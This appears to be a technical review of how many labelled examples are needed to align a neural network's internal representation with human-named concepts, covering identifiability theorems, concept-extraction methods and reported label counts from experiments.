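| Shape | Red | Square | Large | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 010 |
| Large blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| Large red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The "large" column is 0, 1, 1, the same as the column for the first bit of M. The "square" column is 0, 1, 0, the same as the third bit. The "red" column is 0, 0, 1, and the second bit is the opposite in every row, so it must be an inverted copy of "red".

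The method works whenever no two concepts have the same or opposite columns. With k examples, at most 2^(k−1) columns can satisfy this condition together, so for ℓ concepts the analyst needs log₂ ℓ examples, rounded up, plus one, which is six examples for 20 concepts.

The analyst has to choose these examples well, since two concepts may agree by chance in a random batch. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) uses this fact to prove a lower limit. Two independent bits agree on all of k random examples with probability 2^(−k), so picking out the right one of n bits with high confidence takes more than log₂ n examples. The upper limit is not much higher. With 20 independent, evenly split concepts, 13 random examples keep the chance of confusing any two below 5%. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*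 (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) finds that, for continuous and noisy variables as well, a number of labels logarithmic in the number of variables is enough to recover a reordering.

So growth in proportion to ℓ comes from one procedure, turning one knob per concept, and is not the minimum for an aligned M. With this procedure, though, the user only has to know which concept changed and in which direction.

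### A misaligned code that is cheap to decode

The misaligned XOR code belongs to a family of maps in which each bit of M is the XOR of some of the concepts, possibly inverted. For three concepts, 1,344 maps in this family are invertible, and only 48 of those are alignments.

If the analyst knows that M has this form, four labelled shapes are enough to determine the whole map. In the XOR code, the small blue circle has the pattern 000. Making it red gives 100, making it square gives 110 and making it large gives 001. In this family, changing a concept always flips the same bits, whatever the values of the other concepts. Making all three changes flips the first bit twice and the other two once, which gives the correct pattern, 011, for the large red square, a shape the analyst never labelled. In general, ℓ + 1 suitable examples are enough for ℓ concepts. Random sampling takes only slightly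 more, with an average of about 13 examples for ten concepts instead of 11.

The table gives the number of examples that guarantee the right map, depending on what the analyst knows in advance.

| What the analyst knows about the map | Candidate maps, ℓ = 3 | Examples, ℓ = 3 | Examples, ℓ = 10 | Examples, ℓ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is invertible | 40,320 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
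| It mixes concepts by XOR | 1,344 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| It reorders and may invert; one intervention per concept | 48 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| It reorders and may invert; well-chosen labelled examples | 48 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The number of labelled examples needed depends on how many maps the analyst can't rule out, not on misalignment itself. The XOR code and the reshuffled code are both misaligned, but for 20 concepts the XOR family takes 21 examples and the reshuffled family takes more than a million.

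An aligned M can also require many labelled examples, for the same reason. The three shapes above fit the reordered code, but they also fit 119 other invertible maps, most of which are not reorderings. An analyst who cannot exclude those maps still needs seven examples, even though M is aligned. The claim that an aligned M needs only about ℓ examples therefore holds only if the analyst knows or assumes that M is aligned.

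*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) counts the remaining maps for models with a known rule. It writes the conditions a map must meet as a logical formula and uses a program to count the solutions. An analyst can then add a condition, such as "only reorderings" or labels for certain concepts, and see how far the number falls.

The table doesn't include every kind of simple map. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili consider functions of n bits that are sums of terms, each involving at most d bits. "Red" in the XOR code is such a function with d = 2, because it depends on the first two bits of M together. They prove that the number of random examples needed to approximate such a function grows only with the logarithm of n. Their bound grows very quickly with d, so it is useful only when each concept depends on combinations of a few bits.

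### Certainty and average accuracy

A user may not need certainty about every state. If the states are equally common and the analyst labels random images, some states turn up repeatedly while others are still missing. After n draws, the expected share of states with a label is about

1 − e^(−n/N)

With ten concepts and an arbitrary reshuffling, 1,000 random examples cover about 62% of the 1,024 states. Covering 95% takes about 3 · 2^ℓ draws for ℓ concepts, or roughly 3,070 for ten, and identifying the reshuffling with certainty takes about 6,670 on average. For 20 concepts, 95% coverage takes about 3.1 million draws. Accepting some mistakes roughly halves the number of random examples needed for ten concepts, but that number still doubles with every additional concept.

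Accuracy on single concepts overstates how much an explainer has learned. In the ten-concept case, an explainer trained on 1,000 random examples could recognise 62% of the states and would have to guess for the rest. Half of its guesses about any one concept would be right by chance, so it would be about 81% accurate on "red". It might therefore seem to be a decent detector, although it has learned nothing about the states missing from its training examples.

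Checking a finished explainer takes far fewer labelled examples than training one. If the explainer gets all of 59 random labelled examples entirely right, the analyst can be 95% confident that it makes mistakes on fewer than 5% of such images, however many concepts there are. But alignment also has to hold when someone sets the concepts to unusual combinations, and a random sample may contain none of those. Marconato and colleagues note that the exponential growth in combinations makes alignment hard to measure as well as to learn.

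### Labelled examples and concept labels

Each labelled example contains the values of all ℓ concepts, so the user must give ℓ answers per example. For an arbitrary reshuffling, 10 concepts need 1,023 examples, or 10,230 labels, and 20 concepts need almost 21 million labels. At five seconds per label, the labelling would take about 14 hours for 10 concepts and about 29,000 hours for 20.

Counting images and counting answers can rank procedures differently. With 20 concepts and a map known to be a reordering, six well-chosen examples contain 120 concept labels. Twenty interventions involve more images but only 20 answers, because the user reports one change each time. Which procedure takes less effort depends on whether it is harder to obtain a suitable image or to answer a question about it.

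A smaller vocabulary also does not necessarily reduce the number of images the user must label. Suppose M is an arbitrary reshuffling of ten properties and the user cares only about "red". Half of the 1,024 patterns are red, but the analyst cannot tell which ones without labels. The analyst can stop after finding all 512 red patterns or all 512 non-red ones, which takes between 512 and 1,023 labels. The user gives one answer per image instead of ten, but may still have to look at an image of nearly every pattern.

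### Factors that the user cannot name

The nine unused properties in this example behave like the unnamed factors that Marconato and colleagues expect a black box to mix in. Such factors make aligned concepts harder to extract, but Marconato and colleagues do not include this difficulty in their figure of 2^ℓ, because they assume that M and the user's concepts determine each other.

A user of the shapes network who knows only "red" and "large" must match eight patterns to four joint states, with two patterns for each state. There are 8!/2⁴ = 2,520 possible assignments, and the user needs six or seven labelled examples to be certain which is correct. Three would be enough if M contained only the two named concepts. With ℓ named concepts, adding u unnamed yes-or-no factors raises the worst case from 2^ℓ − 1 labelled examples to 2^(ℓ+u) − 1. For ten named concepts, five unnamed factors raise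 it from 1,023 to 32,767.

Unnamed factors require far fewer extra labelled examples if the analyst knows that the map is simple. If the map mixes factors by XOR, each unnamed factor adds one example, so the same five raise the number from 11 to 16. Unnamed factors add even fewer when M keeps every factor in a separate bit. For example, if M has 1,024 independent, evenly split bits and ten of them copy or invert the user's concepts, 19 random labelled examples identify all ten with at least 95% confidence.

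An unnamed factor can also change how the named concepts relate to one another. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth moves onto a smaller sphere, where both distances are shorter. The traveller cannot make sense of this without a concept of depth.

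Parisini and colleagues simulated round and flat worlds 50 times each and measured how strongly directions found without labels contradicted the relation between the two named distances. The contradiction was greater in the round world when they compared directions by their effect on the network's prediction, but ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two worlds. The simulations test whether an analyst can detect a missing concept, not how many extra labels are needed because of it. The example does suggest one way labels can mislead. At any fixed depth, the two distances add up to a constant, so an explainer trained on surface examples could learn to calculate one from the other. It would then be wrong underground, and more surface labels would not correct it.

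### From the worst case to a real network

Real data rarely contain all the joint states in equal numbers, even if each concept can change separately. Suppose that each of 20 concepts is present in a tenth of the images, independently of the others. About 96% of the images then show four concepts or fewer, and these images fall into at most 6,196 states, about 0.6% of all possible states. The number of states needed to cover most of the images still grows exponentially with ℓ, but far more slowly than 2^ℓ. If the concepts exclude one another, the number of states grows only linearly. For example, if an object has exactly one of twenty colours, there are only 20 states.

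Labelling only the common states has a cost, because the rare ones, such as stripes without tall grass, may be what separates two concepts.

The derivation also treats M as if each state had a single pattern. In a real network, thousands of images of large red squares produce thousands of slightly different representations. Without further assumptions, a label for one representation would give no information about the next, and no finite number of labels would be enough. The figure of 2^ℓ therefore assumes that the analyst can tell which representations belong together. Networks make this easier because a small change in the image usually causes a small change in M.

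But smoothness alone doesn't reveal how the groups of representations are arranged. If the images contain no in-between shapes, the eight groups could be laid out like the reshuffled code, and M would still vary smoothly within each group. To infer the meaning of an unlabelled group, the analyst needs some regularity between groups. For example, making a shape red might move M in roughly the same direction for circles and squares. Trained networks seem to have at least some such regularity, since Kim and colleagues could detect colours with a flat boundary at every layer they examined.

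An analyst can test for regularity with few labelled examples. With ten concepts, 11 suitable examples determine an XOR map, which then predicts the state of a twelfth pattern. If M were an arbitrary reshuffling, that prediction would be right only about one time in a thousand. The reshuffled code of the shapes fails this test. Labels for the small blue circle and for the red, square and large versions of it imply that a small red square has the pattern 101, which already belongs to the large blue circle.

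A map can pass the test and still have isolated exceptions. If it follows the XOR rule except that two of the 1,024 patterns are swapped, 100 further random examples have only an 18% chance of including either one. The exponential figure is the number of examples needed to rule out every such exception, assuming only that the map is invertible. This is a worst case. Ten concepts may take five examples or 1,023, depending on how the network arranges them and how much of that arrangement the analyst can safely assume.

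## Which assumptions reduce the number of labelled examples?

Learning the arrangement of M from unlabelled images, and using labels only to attach the names, requires an assumption about the data or the learning method. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without one, no amount of unlabelled data can single out the representation that separates the underlying factors.

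### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Take images that vary in two independent factors, hue and size, each of which follows the same bell curve. Now define two other quantities:

u = (hue + size) / √2

v = (size − hue) / √2

This rotates hue and size by 45 degrees. A two-dimensional bell curve looks the same from every angle, so u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. One program could draw the images from hue and size. Another could start with u and v, compute hue and size from them, and draw the same images equally often. The images are therefore no evidence for one program over the other. A representation with one entry for hue and another for size is disentangled with respect to the first program but entangled with respect to the second, because a change in u changes both entries.

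For independent factors with other continuous distributions, Locatello and colleagues transform each factor to have a normal distribution, rotate the result and reverse the transformation. This gives infinitely many alternative sets of factors, each of which can be converted back to the original set, and in which every new factor depends on every old one. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent.

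When concepts are yes-or-no, an analyst can use the frequency of each pattern in place of labels. Suppose that red, square and large occur independently in 10%, 30% and 45% of the images. The eight shapes then have eight different frequencies, from 1.35% for a large red square to 34.65% for a small blue circle. An analyst who knew the three percentages could decode even the reshuffled code without a single labelled example. But reliably separating the two rarest shapes would take about 30,000 images, and the analyst could not tell two equally common concepts apart. Somebody would also have to supply the percentages, which are themselves information about the user's concepts.

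Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images, using six methods. All six were based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs it from them. The random starting point and the strength of the penalties mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. An analyst may therefore need labels just to choose between models. The theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can use. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally learn the disentangled solution.

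### How much an assumption can save

An assumption saves labels by ruling out candidate maps, as the counts for the shapes showed. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives limits on the saving. Suppose that k + 1 one-to-one maps remain and that each label names one of r symbols. The analyst then needs at least

log_r(k + 1)

labels, rounded up, however cleverly the analyst chooses the questions, and at most r.

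If the symbols are the eight joint states of the shapes, the lower limit is six labels for arbitrary maps, four for XOR maps and two for reorderings. These limits are close to the seven, four and three examples counted earlier.

This count applies to finite lists of maps. When M consists of continuous numbers, infinitely many maps may fit, and the labels are usually noisy.

### Recovering the variables before naming them

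Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables that produced the data, such as an object's position and the colour of the light, together with the causal relations between them. It usually assumes that

X = f(G) + noise

where X is the image, G holds the variables and f is an unknown function that mixes them without losing information. The method trains an encoder to undo f. To get around the impossibility result, it needs some further help, such as the order of the images in time, a record of interventions, or an assumption about the form of f. If the help is sufficient, the encoder recovers every variable, but in an unknown order and possibly with each one transformed. Size might be the third number in M, for example, and appear as its logarithm.

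Fokkema and colleagues use labelled examples only to find the order and the transformations that remain unknown. Ordinary labelled observations are enough for this, so the user doesn't have to perform interventions.

Suppose there are d variables in M and d concepts, each of which depends on one variable. The analyst chooses p features of each variable. With p = 1, the only feature might be the variable itself, which allows only a rescaling. More features allow curved transformations. For each concept, the analyst then predicts the labels from the features of all d variables by minimising

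(1/n) · ‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p · Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖

Here Cᵢ contains the n labels of concept i, Φ contains the features of the n examples, βʲ contains the p weights on variable j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the length of each variable's weight vector, which drives all the weights of an unhelpful variable to exactly zero together. This method is called the group lasso.

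The matching step gives each concept a different variable, choosing the assignment whose lists of weights have the greatest total length. Matching each concept separately to the variable with the longest list can give two concepts the same variable. Suppose the lengths for "red" are 0.9 on the first variable and 0.6 on the second, and those for "large" are 0.8 and 0.1. Both concepts have their longest list on the first variable. Assigning the first variable to "red" and the second to "large" gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while swapping them gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so "large" gets the first variable. A standard algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possible one.

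### The bound on labelled examples

No number of labels can separate two variables that always move together. Fokkema and colleagues therefore limit the correlation between different variables in the labelled sample to 1/(14a), for some a greater than 1. This is at most about 0.07, and the limit is stricter when each variable has several features. Under this condition, the following number of labelled examples is enough:

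n ≥ 64c²σ² · (p + √(8p · log(d/δ)) + 8 · log(d/δ)) / E²

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels.
- E is the largest acceptable error in a variable's weights. To find the right order, it must be no more than half the length of the true weights.
- δ is the acceptable probability of failure.
- c equals 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), so it grows as the permitted correlation grows.

With c = 1, p = 1, σ = E and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3,200 examples for 10 concepts and 5,700 for 1,000 concepts. Multiplying the number of concepts by 100 less than doubles the bound, because d appears only inside a logarithm. Halving the noise would divide both numbers by four.

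These figures are optimistic, because c is always above 1 and gets close to 1 only as the correlations approach zero. If the largest correlation is 0.036, then a = 2 and c is about 4.4, which raises the figure for ten concepts to about 63,000. Even independent variables are slightly correlated in any finite sample, typically by about 1/√n. Allowing for this raises the figure for ten independent variables from 3,200 to roughly 16,000.

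The bound gives a sufficient number of labelled examples, but fewer may be enough. In simulations by Fokkema and colleagues, the number of variables hardly affected the error. With a well-chosen penalty, the method still found the right order when the correlations were far above the limit.

### What a badly separated representation costs

Fokkema and colleagues also applied the method to representations learned by encoders. In the action-sparsity data, a random neural network mixes ten variables into 20 observed numbers. Two encoders, iVAE and DMS-VAE, learned from these numbers and from a record of the actions that had influenced the variables. Unlike iVAE, DMS-VAE also favours explanations in which each action affects few variables.

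The second dataset, Temporal Causal3DIdent, contains images of objects, such as a teapot and a cow, whose positions, rotations, colours and lighting change. The encoders were iVAE and CITRIS-VAE, which was designed for sequences of this kind.

The table gives the ordering error (the share of concepts matched to the wrong variable) for different numbers of labelled examples. All figures are averages over 50 runs with the linear version of the estimator. R² is the share of a concept's variance that its matched variable predicts.

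| Data | Encoder | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | R² at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sparsity | DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Action sparsity | iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Causal3DIdent | CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Causal3DIdent | iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The action-sparsity rows directly show how many more labelled examples misalignment requires, since they use the same data and estimator and differ only in the representation. DMS-VAE's variables needed 20 labelled examples, while iVAE's needed somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, or 50 to 500 times as many.

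The extra labels reduced the ordering error to zero but barely improved iVAE's R², which was 0.25 with 100 examples and 0.28 with 10,000. The labels identified the best match for each concept, but the match was still poor. Even a neural network that could learn any curved relation between a concept and its matched variable reached only 0.31. Either the information about a concept was spread over several variables or the encoder had lost it. An explanation that named these variables after the concepts would be badly misaligned, even with an ordering error of zero.

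On Causal3DIdent, the more specialised encoder, CITRIS-VAE, needed 1,000 labelled examples to reach zero error, while iVAE needed 100. iVAE also had the higher R², so on both datasets the representation whose variables better matched the concepts one to one needed fewer labels.

A real user would probably need more labelled examples than the smallest counts reported. Fokkema and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths and reported the best one for each number of examples, but somebody with only 20 labelled examples could not know which was best. For Causal3DIdent, they also had to sort the 32 numbers in M into groups, one for each variable, by training small networks to predict the true variables. The label counts don't appear to include this step.

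Locatello and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that disentanglement helped later models learn from fewer examples. The two findings are compatible because Fokkema and colleagues' estimator searches for one variable per concept, so it benefits when such variables exist, whereas a general-purpose learner may not use them.

### The assumption about the encoder

The main objection is that the theorem assumes the harder problem, identifying the true variables, is already solved. It requires an encoder that identifies these variables perfectly, apart from their order and individual transformations, and it requires the user's concepts to correspond to them. An analyst of an ordinary black box cannot assume either. There is no obvious reason why a network trained to recognise animals would represent the animal's position as a separate number, and the user may have no name for much of what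 M contains.

Fokkema and colleagues intend their method mainly for concept-based models, whose builders can choose the encoder. Marconato and colleagues' earlier concept-based model, GlanceNets, also relied on a disentangled encoder, but they gave no bound on the number of labels needed.

The encoders in the experiments also had information that most image collections lack. DMS-VAE and iVAE used the record of actions, and on Causal3DIdent both encoders used a record of which variables an intervention had changed at each step. This information partly replaces concept labels, but someone still has to collect it.

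Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that only a logarithmic number of interventions is needed to recover the variables and their causal graph from a finite sample. Each intervention may affect several variables at once, and the analyst need not know or plan which ones. The result applies to variables mixed by a matrix, a much simpler process than the one that turns a scene into a photograph. It also requires data collected under several conditions, which an analyst who receives only a finished network may not have.

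### What ordinary classifiers have in common

A different group of theorems applies to networks that nobody designed to separate variables. They concern the last layer, where a classifier turns M into the probability of each class y using a vector w_y:

p(y) is proportional to exp(w_y · M)

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two such networks that give the same probabilities for every input. For any two classes A and B, the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) is (w_A − w_B) · M. It must be the same in both networks, so

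(w′_A − w′_B) · M′ = (w_A − w_B) · M

where the primes mark the second network. If M has m numbers, the analyst collects m such pairs of classes and puts the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, L′ and L. As long as both matrices are invertible,

M′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ M

The same matrix converts M into M′ for every input. Each representation is a linear transformation of the other, even though the two may look different.

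The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least m + 1 classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are enough for a last layer of 768 numbers, but not for the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50's. A language model usually has enough classes because it chooses among tens of thousands of word-pieces. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models their theorem covers.

The three shapes networks gave identical outputs from codes that no linear map connects. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the networks' later layers apply logical rules instead of a weighted sum. The theorem would also allow only one number in M, because there are only two possible answers.

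This result could let an analyst reuse labels. If the direction for "striped" is already known in one network, the analyst can run unlabelled images through both networks, estimate the matrix and use it to convert the direction for the other network. In practice, the outputs of separately trained networks agree only roughly. Roeder and colleagues' experiments suggest that the representations come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But the theorem only relates networks to one another, so it can't establish that either network represents anything a person would recognise.

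### When a classifier recovers the true variables

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) connects M to the variables behind the data. It assumes that each image comes from a point z on a sphere and that different points give different images. Each class y has a centre, v_y, and its images come from points scattered around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_y · z). A larger κ means a tighter cluster.

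This helps for a similar reason to the argument for two networks. If the classes are equally common, the true logarithm of p(A)/p(B) is κ(v_A − v_B) · z. A perfect classifier must reproduce this value as its own weighted sum of M. If there are enough classes and their centres are spread out enough, M must therefore be a linear function of z. The network learns about variables that nobody labelled because the class probabilities depend on them.

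The theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible value of the usual classification loss and that every class is equally spread out. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for an ordinary photograph collection.

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial data. With 100 classes and 1,000 samples, a linear read-out of M recovered 99.8% of the variance of z when z had five dimensions, 97.2% when it had ten and 82.1% when it had twenty. With five dimensions but very tight clusters, it recovered only 65.5%. These declines occurred even though the data met the assumptions, and twenty variables is a small number for describing a photograph.

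They then trained networks to name only the category of the object in an image and tried to predict other properties from M with a linear function. In one artificial dataset, the correlation between the predicted and true size of the object was 0.99 for a ResNet-18, compared with 0.21 for a linear function of the raw pixels. In a dataset of real photographs, the correlations for horizontal and vertical position were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from the pixels. They left out properties that wrap around, such as a full rotation, because a linear function may not be able to represent them.

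The evidence is weaker for networks trained on ImageNet. Linear classifiers could predict most of the human-annotated properties from these networks significantly better than chance, but that is far short of recovering the properties. Some, such as whether a picture is unusually dark or bright, could also be predicted from the raw pixels or from an untrained network, so those results can't be attributed to training.

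### How many labels a linear mixture needs

A linear mixture is still misaligned, since one entry of M may combine hue, size and position. It also leaves open the choice between hue and size on one side and u and v on the other, which the impossibility result showed unlabelled data cannot settle. But labels can settle it cheaply. If a concept is a linear function of the true variables, and M is an invertible linear function of them too, then

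concept = w · M + b

for some weights w and a constant b. With m numbers in M and graded labels without noise, m + 1 suitable labelled examples determine w and b. This is the continuous counterpart of the XOR family, where ten concepts needed 11 examples.

The number of labelled examples needed depends on the size of M, not on the number of concepts, because each example is labelled with the value of every concept. If M has 768 numbers, 769 examples would be enough for either 20 or 200 concepts, although the user would have to give ten times as many answers for 200.

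Noise increases the number of labelled examples needed. When an analyst fits the weights to n examples by least squares, errors in the weights add about σ²m/n to the average squared error of the predictions, where σ² is the noise variance and m is the number of entries in M. Keeping this to a tenth of the noise variance takes about ten examples per entry, or roughly 7,700 when M has 768 entries. For yes-or-no labels, the number grows roughly in proportion to m divided by the error rate the user will accept. If only a few entries of M matter for each concept, a penalty like the group lasso's can reduce the number of examples needed.

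A linear mixture may also explain part of iVAE's poor result on the action-sparsity data. Suppose M consists of u and v, and the concepts are hue and size. Each entry then predicts half the variance of each concept, so one-to-one matching cannot achieve an R² above 0.5, however many labels the analyst collects. A regression that uses both entries recovers both concepts from three noiseless examples. It is therefore worth checking whether combining several entries improves the fit before collecting more labels.

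The low number of labelled examples depends on the concept being linear in the variables that produced the images. The theorems don't guarantee this, and a user's concept might combine those variables nonlinearly, as "sports car" probably does. The theorems also cover only the last layer, so an analyst who wants to explain an earlier layer has to test for linearity there.

### Recovering only the named concepts

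The user does not need to identify every variable behind a photograph. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) divides the hidden variables into a concept part and a remainder, and aims to identify only the concept part. The data come from several environments, which differ in which concepts are held near particular values. The paper proves that if two models fit all the environments and share the same description of which concepts each environment restricts, and at which values, then they must assign the same value to every concept, whatever the remainder is.

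With this approach, people can also provide collections of pictures instead of a separate set of concept labels for each picture. A collection of strongly striped pictures, for example, gives information about "striped", though someone still has to choose the pictures.

Leaving the remainder unidentified is harmless if the user only wants to read the concepts. But an analyst who changes one concept while holding the remainder fixed could still be misled by the residual, as described earlier. Such experiments also need an assumption about the remainder, or labels for the properties that must stay the same.

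## How many labels have experiments needed?

Some researchers have read a concept from a trained network with about a hundred labelled examples, while others have needed tens of thousands. Their networks, concepts and standards of success differ, and most published counts use a weaker standard than alignment.

### Accuracy is not alignment

The usual test compares a detector's answers with labels held back from training. Marconato and colleagues object that this misses concept leakage. Suppose an explainer extracts "tail" and "fur" from a network that tells cats from dogs. Both animals have both, so neither concept should help to separate them. But if the "fur" score is about 0.95 for dogs and 0.85 for cats, it rounds to the correct "yes" every time and still gives away the animal. They measure leakage as the difference between two average log-likelihoods:

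leakage = (best prediction of the class from the concept values) − (best prediction without them)

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the best classifier using "tail" and "fur" is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, it scores 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. The leakage is the difference, 0.19, even though both detectors are perfectly accurate.

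Linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) is a more direct test of alignment. The analyst collects labelled examples, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts the human concepts from the extracted ones, with a penalty that removes small weights. The score is highest when the predictions are accurate and each extracted concept is used to predict only one human concept. A perfect score implies alignment, because a linear relation to a single concept is both unmixed and monotonic.

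An aligned reading can still score low. If a reading takes the values 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as size goes from 1 to 5, any user could follow it, but a straight line accounts for only 58% of the variance in size. Marconato and colleagues therefore prefer to test one-to-one dependence and monotonicity separately. For one-to-one dependence, they suggest the interventional robustness score, which measures how far a reading moves when someone changes the other concepts. The mutual information gap (MIG) is an alternative that compares how much information the two most informative readings give about a concept. A large gap means one reading holds most of the information.

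For monotonicity, Marconato and colleagues suggest changing one concept between many pairs of values and computing the rank correlation between the size of each change and how far the reading moves. The scrambled size reading (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) scores −0.56 on this test. But the tenfold scale scores only 0.71, because going from size 1 to 3 moves the reading by 990, while going from 3 to 4 moves it by 9,000. Checking whether the readings rise in the same order as the sizes would avoid this problem. They also concede that no existing measure suits concepts that influence one another, such as the temperature and colour of hot metal.

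All these checks need labels of their own, and the interventional ones also need inputs that differ in a single property. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) note in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that researchers often compute disentanglement scores from as many as 10,000 labelled examples. Their own study used 10,000 to evaluate models that had needed only 100 labels. Published label counts usually leave out the labels used for evaluation.

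### Reading concepts from a finished network

The experiments closest to an analyst's situation start with a trained network and add labels afterwards. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, trained a small predictor for each concept at every layer and kept the layer with the lowest error. They then fitted a decision tree or logistic regression to predict the network's outputs from the extracted concepts. In some experiments, the predictors also used unlabelled images by spreading each label to nearby representations.

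The first test of CME used dSprites, a collection of images of white shapes that vary in shape, scale, rotation and position. One network was trained to classify shape, and another to classify the combination of shape and scale. With 100 labelled images, CME read the concepts each task required accurately but did badly on those it did not require. The extracted models gave the same answers as the two networks on 100.0% and 99.3% of test images, respectively. The figures for Net2Vec, an older method that reads concepts from a single layer, were 24.5% and 38.3%, so the number of labels needed depends on the method as well as the network.

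The dataset has 737,280 images, each with its own combination of properties, but the three shapes and six scales make only 18 combinations, so 100 randomly chosen labelled images include each one five or six times on average. Even if the network had shuffled the 18 combinations arbitrarily, labels for 17 of them would have been enough. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether explainers can avoid the exponential worst case.

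Kazhdan and colleagues' second test used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They labelled 15 images per species, a total of 3,000 images and 336,000 concept labels. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 86.3%. Net2Vec scored almost the same, and a concept-based model trained on the full set of labels scored 92%.

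These averages don't show how the errors are distributed across images. If two detectors are each 90% accurate and never fail on the same image, one image in five contains a mistake. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore counted the images with several errors and found at least four wrong concepts in a quarter of them. An explanation that lists many concepts for one bird would often include a false one.

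The extracted bird model agreed with the network on only 74.4% of images. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the network relies on information outside the 112 concepts, because the concept-based model also agreed with it on just 77.5%. Detector errors could also account for part of the gap, since a logistic regression given the true concept labels named the species correctly 96.4% of the time. Kazhdan and colleagues did not vary the number of labelled images, so it is unclear how much more labelling would have helped.

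A follow-up suggests that labels cannot compensate when a network's task depends little on a concept. In *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) gave CME 500 labelled images and varied how strongly the network's task depended on each concept. The weaker the dependence, the less accurately CME predicted the concept. Such a failure can help show what the network uses, but it also means that some of the work of labelling a fixed vocabulary in advance may be wasted.

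### Training a network with few labels

Researchers who train the representation themselves, instead of explaining a black box, can use the labels to shape it. Kazhdan and colleagues trained concept-based models and weakly supervised autoencoders, which learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. Both kinds of model needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. The researchers describe 500 labelled images as about 1% of the annotations, so 40% would be around 20,000 images if the training sets were the same size.

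Locatello and colleagues, by contrast, found 100 labelled images useful on four standard collections of simple images. They compared two ways of using the labels. The first was to train 36 autoencoders without labels and then use the labels to pick the best. MIG and DCI scores computed from 100 labels ranked the models in much the same order as the final tests did. The second was to add a term to the training loss that ties particular numbers in the representation to the labelled properties. With 100 labels, the second approach did better in 70.5% of the comparisons. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse, so the unlabelled images helped a good deal.

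Rough labels worked nearly as well as exact ones. Training with labels still did better in 64.8% of comparisons when each property had at most five values, and in 67.5% when a tenth of the labels were random. If annotators labelled only two properties, the advantage disappeared at 100 labels and returned at 1,000. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many properties coarsely instead of a few precisely.

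The two studies measured success differently, which probably explains most of their disagreement. An autoencoder can keep rotation and position in separate numbers even if their exact values can't be read from those numbers. dSprites has 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction, so 60% average accuracy is hard to reach. In Locatello and colleagues' comparisons, a method won by scoring higher than the others, so the winner could still be poorly aligned.

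The number of labels needed also varies between concepts in the same images. Kazhdan and colleagues found that weakly supervised autoencoders learn visually prominent concepts first, because mistakes about them add the most to the reconstruction error. In their tests, large variations in position made the other concepts harder to learn.

Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) found the same unevenness in more complex scenes in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*. They used CLEVR, a set of artificial images with up to ten objects each. Their autoencoder assigns each object a separate block of numbers, called a slot, and divides each slot into parts for shape, colour, size and material. They trained it on 70,000 images and varied how many had labels. The last column below is a rough calculation of how often the shapes and colours of two objects would all be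 right if errors were independent.

| Labelled images | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Shape and colour of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 2% |
| 3,500 (5%) | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 13% |
| 17,500 (25%) | 84.1% | 82.1% | 97.5% | 93.9% | 48% |
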